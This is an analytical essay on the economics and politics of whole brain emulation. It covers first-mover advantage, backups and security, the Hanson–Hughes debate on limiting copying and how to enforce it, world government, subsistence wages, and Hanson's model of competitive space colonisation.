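Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively recommend developing emulation through open science and free software, as long as computers can be made secure. One argument for openness is that many developers could start at about the same time, so none would get a long lead. But if thieves can take over other people's machines at will, openness also gives every thief the software to run stolen minds on stolen hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness may be more dangerous in that case, and their recommendation relies on some arguments that computers can probably be secured. Eckersley's view in 2015 is consistent with this, but it suggests that securing them would be expensive.

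Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that software that everyone uses can be very hard to break into if enough people invest in its security, but that anyone who does break in can compromise every copy. He thought it was an open question whether using a variety of systems is safer.

Suppose ten cities each have a 5% chance of being successfully attacked in a year. If they all use the same software and share its flaws, there is a 5% chance that an attacker takes all ten. If their systems are independent, there is a 40% chance of losing at least one city but almost no chance of losing them all. Using different software therefore makes losses more frequent but prevents a single flaw from giving one attacker control of every city.

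### What a three-month lead is worth

Being first matters much more in an economy that grows quickly. Suppose two developers start from the same size and double their hardware every month, but one starts three months earlier. By the time the second one starts, the first is eight times as large, and it keeps that ratio as long as both grow at the same rate.

| Time the economy takes to double | Advantage from a three-month lead |
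|---|---|
| 15 years, as in Hanson's figure for today | 1.01 times |
| 1 year | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

In the monthly case, the leader has an 89% chance of winning a war if each side's chance equals its share of the hardware. If each side's chance is instead proportional to the square of its share, the leader's chance is more than 98%.

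This advantage might not last, even though the ratio stays the same. Suppose the leader has 800 units and its rival has 100, and a developer needs 400 units to build weapons that could survive an attack and hit back. The rival will reach 400 in two months, and the leader can disarm it fairly safely only until then. A leader that wants to become a singleton, or just fears what its rival will do with those weapons, has to decide quickly whether to attack.

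The rival can work this out too. If it cares only about staying independent and thinks there is a 60% chance that the leader will disarm it, it does better by attacking now whenever its own attack has more than a 40% chance of success. The leader knows this, which makes it more nervous and more likely to strike, as in a preventive war, except that here both sides have a deadline.

However, a company eight times as strong as another developer could still be weaker than the United States or China. If the leader starts with 1,000 emulations, it needs about 20 doublings to reach a billion. At one doubling a month, governments would have well over a year to inspect, regulate or take over the company. Its emulations would also depend at first on factories and power stations that other people own.

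Growth might not be that fast at first, either. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson as expecting a transition that "lasts roughly a decade" before the economy may start doubling every few months or faster. Early in that decade, a three-month lead might put a developer only a few per cent ahead. By the time the same lead put it ahead by a factor of eight, there could be many more developers, and the leader would have to disarm several of them at once.

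Theft would also reduce the lead. A rival with as much hardware as the leader but no working emulations could close a three-month gap in a day by stealing the software and one template. Poor security would therefore make it harder for one developer to dominate, and would give the leader another reason to act early.

Developers might cooperate. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) describe four plausible futures for emulation and think the most likely is one where people use it for moderately cooperative ends. But they also list whether the culture will be cooperative or competitive as one of the two most uncertain factors, so their forecast is only limited reassurance about the first few months.

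### Whether delay makes the transition more sudden

Hanson argues against delaying emulation. If politics holds it up for some years, computers and other supporting technologies keep improving, so the change is more abrupt when it comes. He thinks sudden transitions carry a greater risk of military and social instability. Eckersley and Sandberg similarly conclude that emulation is safer if it happens sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual.

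*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) tests part of this with a simulation. Emulation arrives once a project can afford enough computing power, a whole brain can be scanned, and neuroscience is advanced enough to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg drew the timing and difficulty of each at random, relying partly on his own guesses, and produced 100,000 scenarios. In half of the scenarios where emulation arrives, it does so before 2064.

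Much depends on which of the technologies needed for emulation comes last. In 56% of the scenarios it is computing power. People then get plenty of warning, because researchers emulate small animals while human brains are still too big for their computers. At the start, a million dollars pays for at most one human emulation. Neuroscience is last in 35%. The breakthrough can then come after years of apparent failure, when few people are paying attention and cheap hardware is already available. Scanning is last in 8%, and a great many emulations may then be copied from a few scanned people.

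If hardware isn't the last technology to be ready, a very large number of emulations could run on the first day. In the half of the scenarios that cluster most closely, a million dollars initially runs fewer than 1,000 emulations, but in the top quarter the number reaches several billion. Sandberg says it is unclear how plausible the extreme cases are. The percentages for which technology is ready last are also sensitive to the data used. With older data on computing power, neuroscience was last in 51% of scenarios and hardware in only 32%.

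This complicates another conclusion of *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Early scanning would increase the number of emulations at the start, and if they came from many different people, no single lineage could easily dominate. But understanding would then come last or nearly last, the case with the least warning in Sandberg's model. Only slow progress in hardware gives both a gradual start and a wide choice of people to emulate. Eckersley and Sandberg call their prediction about scanning weaker than the one about speed.

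One reply to Hanson is that delay also gives people time to prepare. They could rebuild hardware, decide who owns a brain scan and negotiate treaties before anybody has a lead to protect. If hardware prices halve every two years, a ten-year delay lets the first developer run 32 times as many emulations on the same budget, say 32,000 instead of 1,000. If the number of emulations then doubles every month, it reaches a billion in 15 months instead of 20. Ten more years to prepare would therefore shorten the transition itself by five months.

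That looks like a good exchange if people use the ten years. They might not, because governments seldom prepare for a technology that most voters think is science fiction. Governments could also learn more from five months of studying real emulations than from a decade of speculation. The exchange is much worse in the extreme cases, because if a developer can run a billion emulations on the first day, there would be no transition to learn from.

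Hanson also points out that without a world government or a strong international agreement, a ban in one country would probably only move the technology to another, and that some people might carry on in secret. A careful country could then lose its lead to a reckless one. This is a better argument against a unilateral ban than against an agreed delay.

Delay can make a new technology less disruptive. In a footnote, Hanson says this of machines that build things atom by atom, because ordinary manufacturing would have nearly caught up by the time they arrived. The same could be true of emulations if AI improves in the meantime. Emulated lawyers, for example, would hardly disrupt an economy where software already did most of the legal work.

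Trying to speed things up is also risky, because partial emulations would come first and, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues, would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. In Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophes, sees a case for delaying the underlying research until people know whether uploading is a good idea. But he notes that brain research and imaging have many other uses, especially in medicine, and thinks their near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks.

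### A few bombs

Baum also objects to Hanson's picture of emulations living in a few giant cities. He argues that in a war, a few big bombs could kill the whole population. He thinks this danger might outweigh any skill emulations have at dealing with existing threats such as climate change and nuclear weapons.

They would have a strong reason to live close together anyway. A signal takes about a hundredth of a second to travel through 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre and back, which would feel like 2.6 seconds to an emulation running at 260 times human speed. People can work with that delay in every exchange, but a lineage that spread its workers out would lose business to one that kept them in the same building.

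An attacker might not need bombs. Eckersley told Open Philanthropy that a Californian electrical substation took 27 days to repair after a sniper attacked it in 2013. If the economy doubled every month, a city that lost power for that long would miss almost a whole doubling. Its emulations could resume where they stopped, but fast emulations elsewhere would have lived through 19 years.

Distant backups are the main answer to Baum. If a lineage keeps its templates in another country or in space, bombs can destroy its hardware and most of its running copies without ending the lineage. But it still needs hardware to regrow. If 1% of its hardware survives, it needs nearly seven doublings to return to its old size, and unattacked rivals will have grown a hundredfold by then.

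Backups also protect lineages better than individuals. If an emulation running at 260 times human speed saves her state once a day, an attack could erase more than eight months of her memories. To lose no more than one subjective day, she would have to save every five and a half minutes. If a brain takes 10^15 bits, as Hanson estimates, sending each full save to a distant site would require about three trillion bits a second for her alone. Sending only the changes would require less, but an emulation on a subsistence wage might be unable to afford even that.

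Each extra backup is also another target for thieves. Suppose a war would destroy any given site with a probability of 50%, and a thief has a 1% chance of getting into it in a year. If the risks are independent, this is how the danger changes with the number of sites:

| Backup sites | Chance that a war destroys them all | Chance that a thief gets into at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
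| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 100 | practically zero | 63% |

Encryption would help if the lineage kept the keys somewhere else, though it would then have to protect them from both bombs and thieves. A lineage that fears extinction will want many backups, while one that mainly fears slavery may prefer very few.

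## Whether copying could be limited

Lineages that multiply quickly can push wages down to running costs and frighten slower-growing rivals into war, so an obvious remedy is to limit copying by law. The sociologist James Hughes pressed Hanson on this in a mailing-list argument in the spring of 2006, which they published the next year. Hughes had called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in an earlier book. Hanson protested that it was a forecast rather than a recommendation, and that economists usually start with a lightly regulated world because it is the simplest to analyse.

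### Laws on hours, pay and numbers

Hughes wants limits on reproduction. He thinks the right to reproduce has to be balanced against other rights, and that people who don't exist yet have no rights. He would also limit the working week to 50 hours, ban drugs and implants that make workers loyal, require emulations to spend at least 30% of their computing time on themselves, and provide a basic income paid for by the rich.

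Hanson answered that wages can stay far above running costs only if the law prevents the vast majority of emulations from existing. Hughes objected that minimum wages and safety laws also raise pay, but he agreed that these would give people less reason to make copies, much as compulsory schooling gave parents less reason to have children as workers. In the earlier wage model, with a = 1/2, keeping wages at ten times the running cost requires limiting emulations to one in 100 of the number that free copying would produce. At 100 times the running cost, the limit is one in 10,000.

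Hughes's rule about free time requires much less. An emulation who keeps 30% of her computing time for herself costs $1.43 to run for every dollar's worth of time she spends working. Wages would settle at that level, and the population would be about 30% smaller than under free copying. She would still have no savings, but she would have time for a life outside work.

A basic income would not help emulations if copying stayed unrestricted. Suppose running an emulation costs $1, and a 25% tax on income from capital pays each emulation 20 cents. Lineages can then keep copying until the wage falls to 80 cents. The population grows by 56%, and each emulation still has $1. The government could instead pay each lineage a fixed sum, which would not reward copying, but a member of a very large lineage would get almost nothing.

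Hanson asked Hughes whom he wanted to tax and whom he wanted to help. A million copies who earn $1 each are poor as individuals, but their lineage has done better than any other in numbers. A tax on emulations to support unemployed humans would take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. Hughes said that taking from the rich and giving to the poor would "do nicely", but admitted he didn't know whether to treat a lineage as one rich person or many poor ones. He suggested that a legislature might need two chambers, one for personalities and one for bodies.

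Voting rights matter a lot for any limit on copies. If each copy has a vote and costs $1 a year to run, a lineage can make enough copies of itself to form a majority. An elected government that limits copying could then lose power to the people who break the limit.

### John Smith's hidden workers

Hanson gave an example of how tempting it would be to cheat. An emulation called John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Each costs $1 a year to run, but the legal wage is $100 a year, so obeying the law would cost him $1,000,000 a year. Secretly running 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000, plus the cost of hiding the computers. He would save money by cheating as long as hiding them cost less than $990,000 a year, which is 99 times the cost of running the copies.

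The temptation depends on how far the legal wage exceeds the running cost. In the table, the second column uses the wage model with a = 1/2, and the last column assumes John has a 1% chance of being caught each year.

| Legal wage | Emulations in work, compared with free copying | Most John could save in a year | Fine needed to deter him |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 25% | $10,000 | $1 million |
| $10 | 1% | $90,000 | $9 million |
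| $100 | 0.01% | $990,000 | $99 million |

A fine deters John only up to the amount he can pay, so at the higher wages, inspectors would have to catch far more than 1% of cheats. Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising wages more than tenfold. He gave no calculation for that figure, and the limit could easily be threefold or thirtyfold, but he is right that enforcement gets harder as the legal wage rises.

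Hughes compared limiting copying to enforcing speed limits. He drove over the limit every day and had received two tickets in ten years, because catching most speeders would take about ten times as many police. A tracker in every car would catch them cheaply, and voters could then decide whether they really wanted the limit. He expected surveillance of emulations to become cheaper in the same way.

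Unlike speeding drivers, hidden copies can multiply. If they double every month, inspectors must find half of them each month to stop their numbers from growing. If they grow by 10% a month, finding about 9% is enough. Since each copy needs a machine to run on, governments might do better to control sales of new hardware than to search for copies.

### What inspectors would have to look for

According to Hanson, inspectors might need to check every computer that could run emulations nearly as efficiently as purpose-built hardware. These checks would be fairly easy with today's processors, because an emulation would need so many of them. Even on Hanson's low estimate of the memory a brain needs, one emulation would take about 430 of the biggest processors, and John would have to hide more than four million.

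But nobody could run an emulation for $1 a year on such machines. The example requires something closer to the tiny brain that Hanson described in 1994, which thinks at 260 times human speed on 16 watts. Thirty-nine of those could do the work of 10,000 people on about 620 watts, less than a toaster uses. Inspectors would need the power to search any house to find them. A limit on copying would therefore be easiest to enforce in the early years, when there are few emulations.

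Hanson instead suggests estimating how many workers a product needs and comparing that with the number on the payroll. This would catch a law firm that had ten registered lawyers and did the work of 10,000. It would be less useful against moderate cheating, because a firm that uses rested copies for short jobs might get four times as much work from each machine as its competitors without cheating.

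Hanson assumes that John's copies would not report him. Some of them might, since they work for $1 in a world where the legal wage is $100. If each of 10,000 copies had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going to the police in a year, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The government could encourage them by offering informers a legal job, but if it gave legal status to every hidden copy, people would make hidden copies to get them legal status. John could also delete his copies every evening, before any of them had second thoughts.

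If the government obeys its own wage law, each emulated inspector costs $100 a year, while each copy that John assigns to outwitting the inspectors costs $1. The government could exempt its police from the law, but it would then have the only large, cheap workforce of copies in the world.

### Countries outside the rules

None of this enforcement works if John can move to a country with no minimum wage. Hanson called such places "free wage zones" and said that preventing them would require global governance, and Hughes agreed.

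One small country would be enough to undermine limits on copying. Suppose countries with 99% of the world's output restrict copying and grow by 5% a year, while a country with the other 1% allows it. If that country's economy doubles every month, it will be bigger than all the others combined in less than seven months. If hardware shortages slow its growth to one doubling every two years, overtaking them will take about 15 years, which is long enough to negotiate.

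At the end of the debate, Hughes recommended a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom worried that competition would favour minds that had given up everything that made their lives worth living. He thought that banning the technologies responsible would make everyone give up too much, and preferred a singleton, which would let competition continue but steer it away from bad results. As Hughes describes it, a singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone had to follow. It could leave most of life alone as long as nobody could defy it on the matters it did control.

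Tomasik (2013) reports in *The Future of Darwinism* that Bostrom thinks it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Hughes cared more about what kind of singleton it would be. He wanted a world authority that people could hold to account and replace. He said an AI ruler that people accepted but couldn't remove would be a benevolent monarchy.

### How the remedy could start a war

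A world government could come about by consent or by conquest, and Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, expects a mixture of the two. International bodies today generally can't use force. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it believes is building a bomb, but it can't make the country stop. A limit on copying would have to cover every country, and Assadi notes that it is much easier to imagine nearly every country joining a world government voluntarily than all of them.

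The last country to join an agreement to limit copying would have a strong bargaining position, because it could expect to dominate the world within months by staying out. The others could pay it to join, but then every country would want to be last. If they couldn't agree on a price, the others would have to attack soon or be overtaken. The limit would have helped cause this preventive war by slowing down every country that obeyed it. If all countries allowed copying and grew at similar rates, none would have this reason to attack.

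A country with 1% of the world's output would probably give in to the rest of the world without a fight, unless it had weapons that could do unacceptable damage to an attacker. Assadi points out that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

Two blocs of equal strength would be in more danger. Both would prefer some division of the world's resources to a destructive war, but they can't easily share an authority that nobody can challenge, because whichever bloc gains control of it can later take the rest. Founding a singleton therefore involves the same commitment problem as peace between a growing lineage and a declining one. A bloc that expects to lose control of the new authority may prefer to fight while it still has an army.

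Emulation might also let one country impose a world government. Assadi writes that the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% to 95%. That would end competition between countries, but only after one of them gained the kind of dangerous lead that a three-month head start could produce.

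Hanson's critics can't assume that limiting copying would be more peaceful than allowing it. If emulations compete by making more copies of themselves, the losers end up poor or switched off, but nobody has to control everyone else. Enforcing a limit would require that control, and the groups that expect to grow fastest would lose the most from the limit.

### Trusted copies as inspectors

Shulman suggested that superorganisms could make copying easier to limit, because the loyalty and coordination that make them dangerous could also help solve global coordination problems. In a passage quoted on Overcoming Bias, he proposed testing their loyalty, including with staged situations.

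Rival blocs could use these tests to enforce a treaty. They could choose a template together, test her until both were satisfied, and send copies of her to inspect every computer centre. Each inspector would be a fresh copy of the same saved version, so neither side would have to worry that the other had bribed her beforehand.

However, every inspector would share any hidden fault in the template. Assadi discusses a similar plan for "treaty bots", robots that rivals would build together to enforce their agreements, and warns that one side might sabotage them. He cites a 2015 contest to write warhead-checking software that looked correct but secretly gave false results. The winning program would accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. If experts can miss a trick in a program written to be read,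 they could also miss one in a brain.

The blocs might do better to send inspectors in pairs, one chosen by each side, so that neither side has to trust the other's template. Either inspector could report a violation. An inspector could also make up a violation, but the two sides could then send more inspectors to check.

Assadi also mentions deposits that countries would forfeit if they broke a treaty. These might work for a climate treaty, where cheating saves a limited amount of money. But a country that doubled its emulations every month for a year would have 4,096 times as many, and no deposit it could afford would outweigh that gain.

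### Permanent tyranny

An authority that could enforce a worldwide limit on copies would have powers a tyrant would want. It could search any house, run police more cheaply than anyone else could, and test its officers for obedience. Hughes conceded that democracies can unwisely spend huge sums on enforcement and destroy their own liberties, and gave the American response to terrorism as an example.

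A world tyranny could also last longer than a national one. Caplan, quoted by Assadi, argues that its rulers could let the economy stagnate because they would have no free country to compare theirs with and no rival to fall behind. Assadi notes that values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. An emulated ruler would not have to die, and if her guards were replaced every morning with new copies of a loyal template, they would have little time to turn against her.

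Such a regime might still decay. Hanson has argued that a world government could get steadily worse at its job because it has no competitors, as firms and legal systems do. Such decay might free people from a tyranny, but it could equally bring down a good government that limits copying. If that government collapsed after 1,000 years, competition would start again.

Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how bad uncontrolled competition would be. Suppose a well-run world authority is worth 1, a tyranny −1, and free competition v. If t is the chance that the authority becomes a tyranny, creating it is the better choice when

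1 − 2t > v

Someone who thinks free competition would be half as good as a well-run authority should accept a risk of tyranny of up to 25%, but only up to 5% if they think competition would be nine-tenths as good. Both limits would be lower if the attempt itself might start a war.

### Escapes that need no world government

In *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, the computer scientist Wei Dai lists six ways to keep incomes above subsistence. One is a singleton, or central authority, and another is the spread of ideas that divert people from reproducing. The other four don't depend on either.

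With strong enough defences, a country or even a family could limit its own numbers and keep everyone else out. Assadi gives the Andaman Islanders as a possible precedent, since they could keep hunting and gathering as long as farmers had no ships that could reach them. A commenter, apparently Hanson, objects that this would protect incomes only inside the defended places, and the typical person would still be poor. The defences would also have to be extraordinary, because if the population outside grows 10,000-fold, each defender faces 10,000 times as many possible attackers.

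In Dai's scenario, a country with too many people and too few machines becomes weak, so powerful countries would limit their populations. If the wage model is right, this limit would come too late to keep emulations' wages above their running costs. After paying running costs, a country has Y − cN left for weapons, and this amount is highest when one more worker adds exactly c to output. At that point the wage already equals the running cost, so emulations would be better off only if they also shared the income from machines.

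Unlimited economic growth would help only if it kept ahead of copying, which could mean doubling every month forever. Hanson replied that he couldn't prove physics limits the value people can get from each atom, but that our best understanding suggests it does. The last possibility is that wars, diseases or other disasters keep numbers down. In the wage model, a disaster that killed three-quarters of all emulations but spared the machines would double wages, but if the surviving population doubled every month, wages would return to their old level in two months.

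Assadi reduces the possible escapes to three: a world government, strong agreements among many parties, and a strong advantage for defenders. If competition is bound to decide the future without any of them, the probability that it does so is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong agreements) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each probability assumes that the earlier escapes have failed. Someone who gives each escape an even chance must put the probability at 12.5% or more. To get it below 1% by treating the three alike, one would have to think each more than 78% likely. Assadi doesn't propose any numbers himself. His point is that nobody can dismiss this future without being very confident about at least one escape.

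Values might also survive without any limit on competition. A lineage that loves music could work as hard and copy itself as fast as its rivals, and start playing music once it was safe. But it would have to make sure that its distant copies still loved music, and a rival that didn't care what its copies wanted could skip that work. Even a small advantage would let the rival outgrow it in the end.

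The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this kind of handicap in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Carlsmith thinks that intelligence, consciousness and cooperation might persist because they are useful, but that unrestrained competition could plausibly remove much of what people care about most. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge points out that Malthusian competition produced human values, which is a good reason to doubt that competition always destroys them. But our ancestors had to find partners and bring up children, and emulations could multiply without doing either.

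## What the outcome would be if reproduction decides

Suppose nobody limits copying or starts a war. Lineages compete by paying for copies, courts enforce debts, and everyone keeps what they own. Output would rise enormously, but most of the people producing it would earn barely enough to exist. Biological humans would live on whatever capital they had when their wages fell.

### Humans with capital and humans without

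Hanson told Klein (2016) in *Q&A With Robin Hanson* that all humans would have to retire, though as a group they would be rich and quickly get richer. In 1994 he had gone further, claiming that it is possible to make almost everyone better off. People would lose their earning power, but total wealth would rise, so anyone with enough other wealth would gain more than they lost.

In the wage model, "enough" is very little. With a = 1/2, free copying cuts wages from $100 an hour to $1 and raises the income of capital owners 100-fold. Owners receive half of all output, so before the change the average worker also gets $100 from capital for each hour of work. If humans own all the capital and keep it, their incomes change like this:

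| Capital income before, per hour of work | Total income before | Total income after |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | $1 |
| $0.50 | $100.50 | $51 |
| $1 | $101 | $101 |
| $10 | $110 | $1,001 |
| $100 (average) | $200 | $10,001 |

A worker with 1% of the average holding breaks even. Someone who owns nothing loses 99% of her income, leaving her $1 an hour, which is enough to run an emulation but may not be enough to feed a human.

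The losses also come before the gains. The worker with $10 of capital income first sees her total income fall from $110 to about $63. It returns to $110 only when wages have fallen tenfold and the number of workers has risen 100-fold. That takes less than seven months if the number of workers doubles every month, but 13 years if it doubles every two years. Slow growth gives governments more time to react but prolongs the worst period for people with modest savings.

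Hanson's claim holds only if most people own a mixture of assets, including shares in firms that lend to emulations, and a large part of emulations' wages goes towards repaying those loans. He thinks competition among emulations would ensure the second condition, as long as the law lets lenders protect themselves against default. The first is harder to meet because most workers' main asset is their own ability to work, and tax laws encourage people to put their savings into a house.

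Hanson suggests letting people trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. Suppose a worker with no capital earns $100 an hour and trades a tenth of her wage for shares that yield $10 an hour. If the transition cuts her wage to $1 and raises the yield on her shares to $1,000, she has about $1,001 an hour, and the buyer gets 10 cents. But no buyer who expected emulations to arrive would accept that trade, so workers would have to diversify years ahead. Hanson admits that many people may not bother, and may later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

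If politicians have to act, Hanson would rather they taxed emulations and copying than banned them, and gave the money to the people who lose out. In the wage model, a tax of one cent an hour on each emulation reduces the number of emulations by 2% and raises about $98 an hour for every original worker, almost as much as a worker without capital loses. Hanson notes that governments would struggle to identify the losers and have often failed to make such deals in the past. The money would also have to cross borders if most emulations lived in a few cities, because a handful of governments would collect the tax while most of the losers would live in other countries.

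Even rich humans would own a shrinking share of the economy. Hanson tells people who don't want to become highly copied emulations to expect to leave "a rich but marginalized lineage". On Econlib, Caplan objects to the word "marginalized", arguing that nobody would use it for foragers and subsistence farmers if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets.

Whether Hanson or Caplan is right depends on how long the arrangement lasts. Suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth but spend some of their income, so their wealth grows 5 percentage points a month more slowly than the emulations' wealth. Humans would still own 73% after two years, but only about 2% after ten. Hanson thinks the era of emulations may last just a year or two, in which case Caplan's description fits that era better than Hanson's does.

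In another Econlib (2016) post, Caplan calls the humans in this scenario "true rentiers", who hold most of the wealth and contribute nothing to the economy. Their income would last only as long as emulations respected their property, and the danger of revolt makes that uncertain. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a poorer version in which most humans scrape by on savings or state subsidies and may not be able to afford the anti-ageing medicine that others use. According to *Superintelligence 18*, a post from an online reading group on the book, this is unlikely if humans have some investments, don't lose too much of their property to theft or trickery, and don't multiply too fast. People who never had investments could still end up this poor.

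### What emulations would get

Hanson told Klein that emulations would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, and that most would be "spurs" that last a few hours before they end or retire. The others would have a useful career of perhaps a subjective century, or about five weeks of real time, before they had to retire to a slower, cheaper speed.

Since most emulations would be copies of a few hundred people, nearly all of today's humans would have hardly any emulated descendants. Rare skill would no longer earn much of a premium, but the owner of a server hall could still be a billionaire. Hanson notes in *The Age of Em*, in a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, that inequality of wealth need not fall along with inequality of wages.

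Few emulations would raise children. Hanson thinks the desire for children may be the hardest human value to change, but early technology probably couldn't create a baby's brain or model how it develops. Even once it could, children would be a poor investment. Twenty years of childhood at $1 an hour costs about $175,000. An adult who earns 10 cents an hour more than she costs to run would need 200 years to repay that, twice as long as her career. Emulations could still have children for love, but lineages that did so often would grow more slowly.

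Hanson doesn't think the members of a much-copied lineage should regard their poverty as a loss. By making copies, they show they prefer many poorer copies to a single richer one, much as parents choose the expense of children over a life of leisure. A human with savings who didn't want to make that choice could become an emulation, refuse to make copies, and live on her investments indefinitely.

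### Low income and low welfare

In another passage that Caplan quotes, Hanson writes that poor emulations need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or grime, and that they could have excellent entertainment in their free time. Their poverty would not carry the low status it has in rich societies, because most other emulations would be poor too. In a comment under *Superintelligence 18*, he adds that their surroundings would look very luxurious to us.

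Such comforts may cost little compared with running the mind that enjoys them. If running a brain costs $1 an hour and simulating a seaside villa takes 2% as much computing, the villa costs 2 cents an hour. But an hour off work on the beach also uses $1 of hardware time for the brain and earns nothing. Emulations would therefore be shorter of free time than of comforts, and how good their lives were would depend mostly on how they felt while working.

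In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2017) warns readers not to judge whether such work would be fun by how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their loved ones again. He considers people's average experience at work today slightly more relevant. Employers would also probably select people who like working. According to *Superintelligence 18*, he also asks whether happiness makes people work harder, because competition would favour happy workers if it does and anxious workers if anxiety is more effective.

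A commenter in the reading group objected that emulations who enjoyed luxury would lose out to those who were indifferent to it and focused entirely on work. Hanson answered that their surroundings could be luxurious as long as they were "not overly distracting". He is probably right about a pleasant office, but the objection is stronger for friendships and free evenings, which take up time that could be spent working.

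Hanson also tries to reassure readers by noting that almost all animals and humans in history have lived at subsistence. Caplan replies on Econlib that a middle-class parent who heard this about her child's future would feel worse. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) reports that, in surveys, poor people don't romanticize poverty as some others do. This is limited evidence about emulations, who would not have to go hungry or fall ill. But they would still live under the threat of eviction.

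### Minds without enjoyment or consciousness

So far, emulations have remained recognisably human. In "The Future of Human Evolution", Bostrom describes two ways in which peaceful competition could change that.

In one scenario Bostrom describes, minds stop enjoying themselves. People joke, dance, play and make art partly to show others that they are healthy and clever. Bostrom suggests that these displays helped our ancestors but might stop being worthwhile, for instance if employers and partners could measure ability directly. Minds that gave them up would get more done, and the minds that reproduced most might live lives of constant drudgery.

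In the other outcome, minds stop being conscious. An emulation might find it cheaper to rent a specialised program for arithmetic than to use her own brain, and later to rent others for vision, language and planning. Eventually the economy might consist of programs that trade with one another, none of them conscious or part of a conscious mind.

Neither change has to save much. In an earlier example, a lawyer who got 2% more done put all her rivals out of work. A lawyer who stopped spending 2% of her working time on music would have about the same advantage.

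Some of Hanson's critics think that something like this is bound to happen once minds can edit themselves and each other. Every agent competes with many others for the resources it needs to survive. An agent with an early advantage can make room for love, hobbies or principles for a while, but eventually rivals copy the advantage or the agent's own descendants use it up. After that, an agent survives only if it always takes the most profitable option, so it has no real freedom to choose. The economy could be extremely rich and inventive with nobody left to enjoy it. The critics' one hope, which they admit is very speculative, is that economic activity among countless mindless agents might behave like a new kind of physics, in which patterns reproduce, evolve and eventually think.

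This conclusion may be too strong. Competitors would still have to act on incomplete information, so they would need hunches and judgement. Awareness of their own thinking may help them catch mistakes and explain themselves to others. If consciousness is useful in these ways, competition would preserve it.

It may also be impossible to remove consciousness during the period Hanson describes. When a reader on Econlib suggested keeping an emulation's intellect and eliminating its self-awareness, Hanson replied that we don't know of any self-awareness part that someone could cut out while leaving the rest working. His scenario assumes that engineers can copy a brain long before they understand it, although the reader thought that anyone able to emulate a brain would understand it far better than we do. On Hanson's assumption, emulations would probably lose consciousness later, if at all. They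 could lose enjoyment sooner, because that only requires selection among people who already differ in how much they want to do besides work.

### Colonists who spend everything on speed

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) describes how competition could use up resources on an even larger scale. It models colonists who spread through space by launching "seeds" towards star systems and other "oases". Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one belongs to whoever lands first. If colonists vary in their values and the process continues for long enough, the fastest-moving colonists will occupy the frontier, whatever the first colonists wanted.

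Let R be the resources that a colony has built up for launching seeds, C the cost of each seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The number of new colonies it founds is then

G = R/(C × A)

Frontier colonists maximise x/T, the distance between colonies divided by the time between generations, while keeping G, the average number of successful new colonies each colony founds, at 1 or more. If G were above 1, some colonists could launch a little earlier with fewer seeds and pull ahead. So G is 1 at the front.

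Suppose a new colony has enough resources to build one seed, its resources double every ten years, and a journey of 50 light years takes 100 years and destroys 999 of every 1,000 seeds. A colony that grows for 200 years before launching can send about a million seeds and found about 1,000 colonies, but its frontier advances only 50 light years every 300 years. A colony that launches after 100 years sends 1,024 seeds and founds about one colony, but its frontier advances 50 light years every 200 years. The colonists who launch earlier reach every new star first, even though nearly all their seeds are lost on the way.

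In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that the strategies and values of our descendants on the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. In his model, space colonists would use whatever supports fast growth and pass over much of the rest, as a wildfire burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Those who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Hanson developed the model partly to explain why we see no aliens. He concedes that it leaves out slower waves of colonists with different values and doesn't carefully consider coordination among colonies.

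*Space races* notes that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, which gives selection many generations to act, while long-range colonisation would take only a few. Crossing 10 billion light years takes 200 million generations in steps of 50 light years, but only ten in steps of a billion light years.

Colonists who cared about happy lives could race to claim resources first and use them to support such lives later. Storing that goal in a probe would add almost nothing to its weight. If the extra weight slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, then after 10 billion light years it would be a hundredth of a light year behind a rival without the goal. The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can travel, so the rival could not extend its lead forever. But the colonists would have to keep their values for billions of years and then defend what they had settled.

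### Whether many poor lives are a good outcome

Hanson thinks the outcome would be good if emulations stay conscious and live as he expects, because they would add trillions of lives worth living to the billions of human lives that would exist anyway.

This resembles what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. In his version, as given on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, for any population of at least ten billion people who all live very well, some much larger population would be better, even if its members' lives were barely worth living. This appears to follow from totalism, which Nebel defines in *Totalism without Repugnance* as the view that one distribution of well-being is better than another exactly when its sum is greater. Many philosophers reject totalism for this reason.

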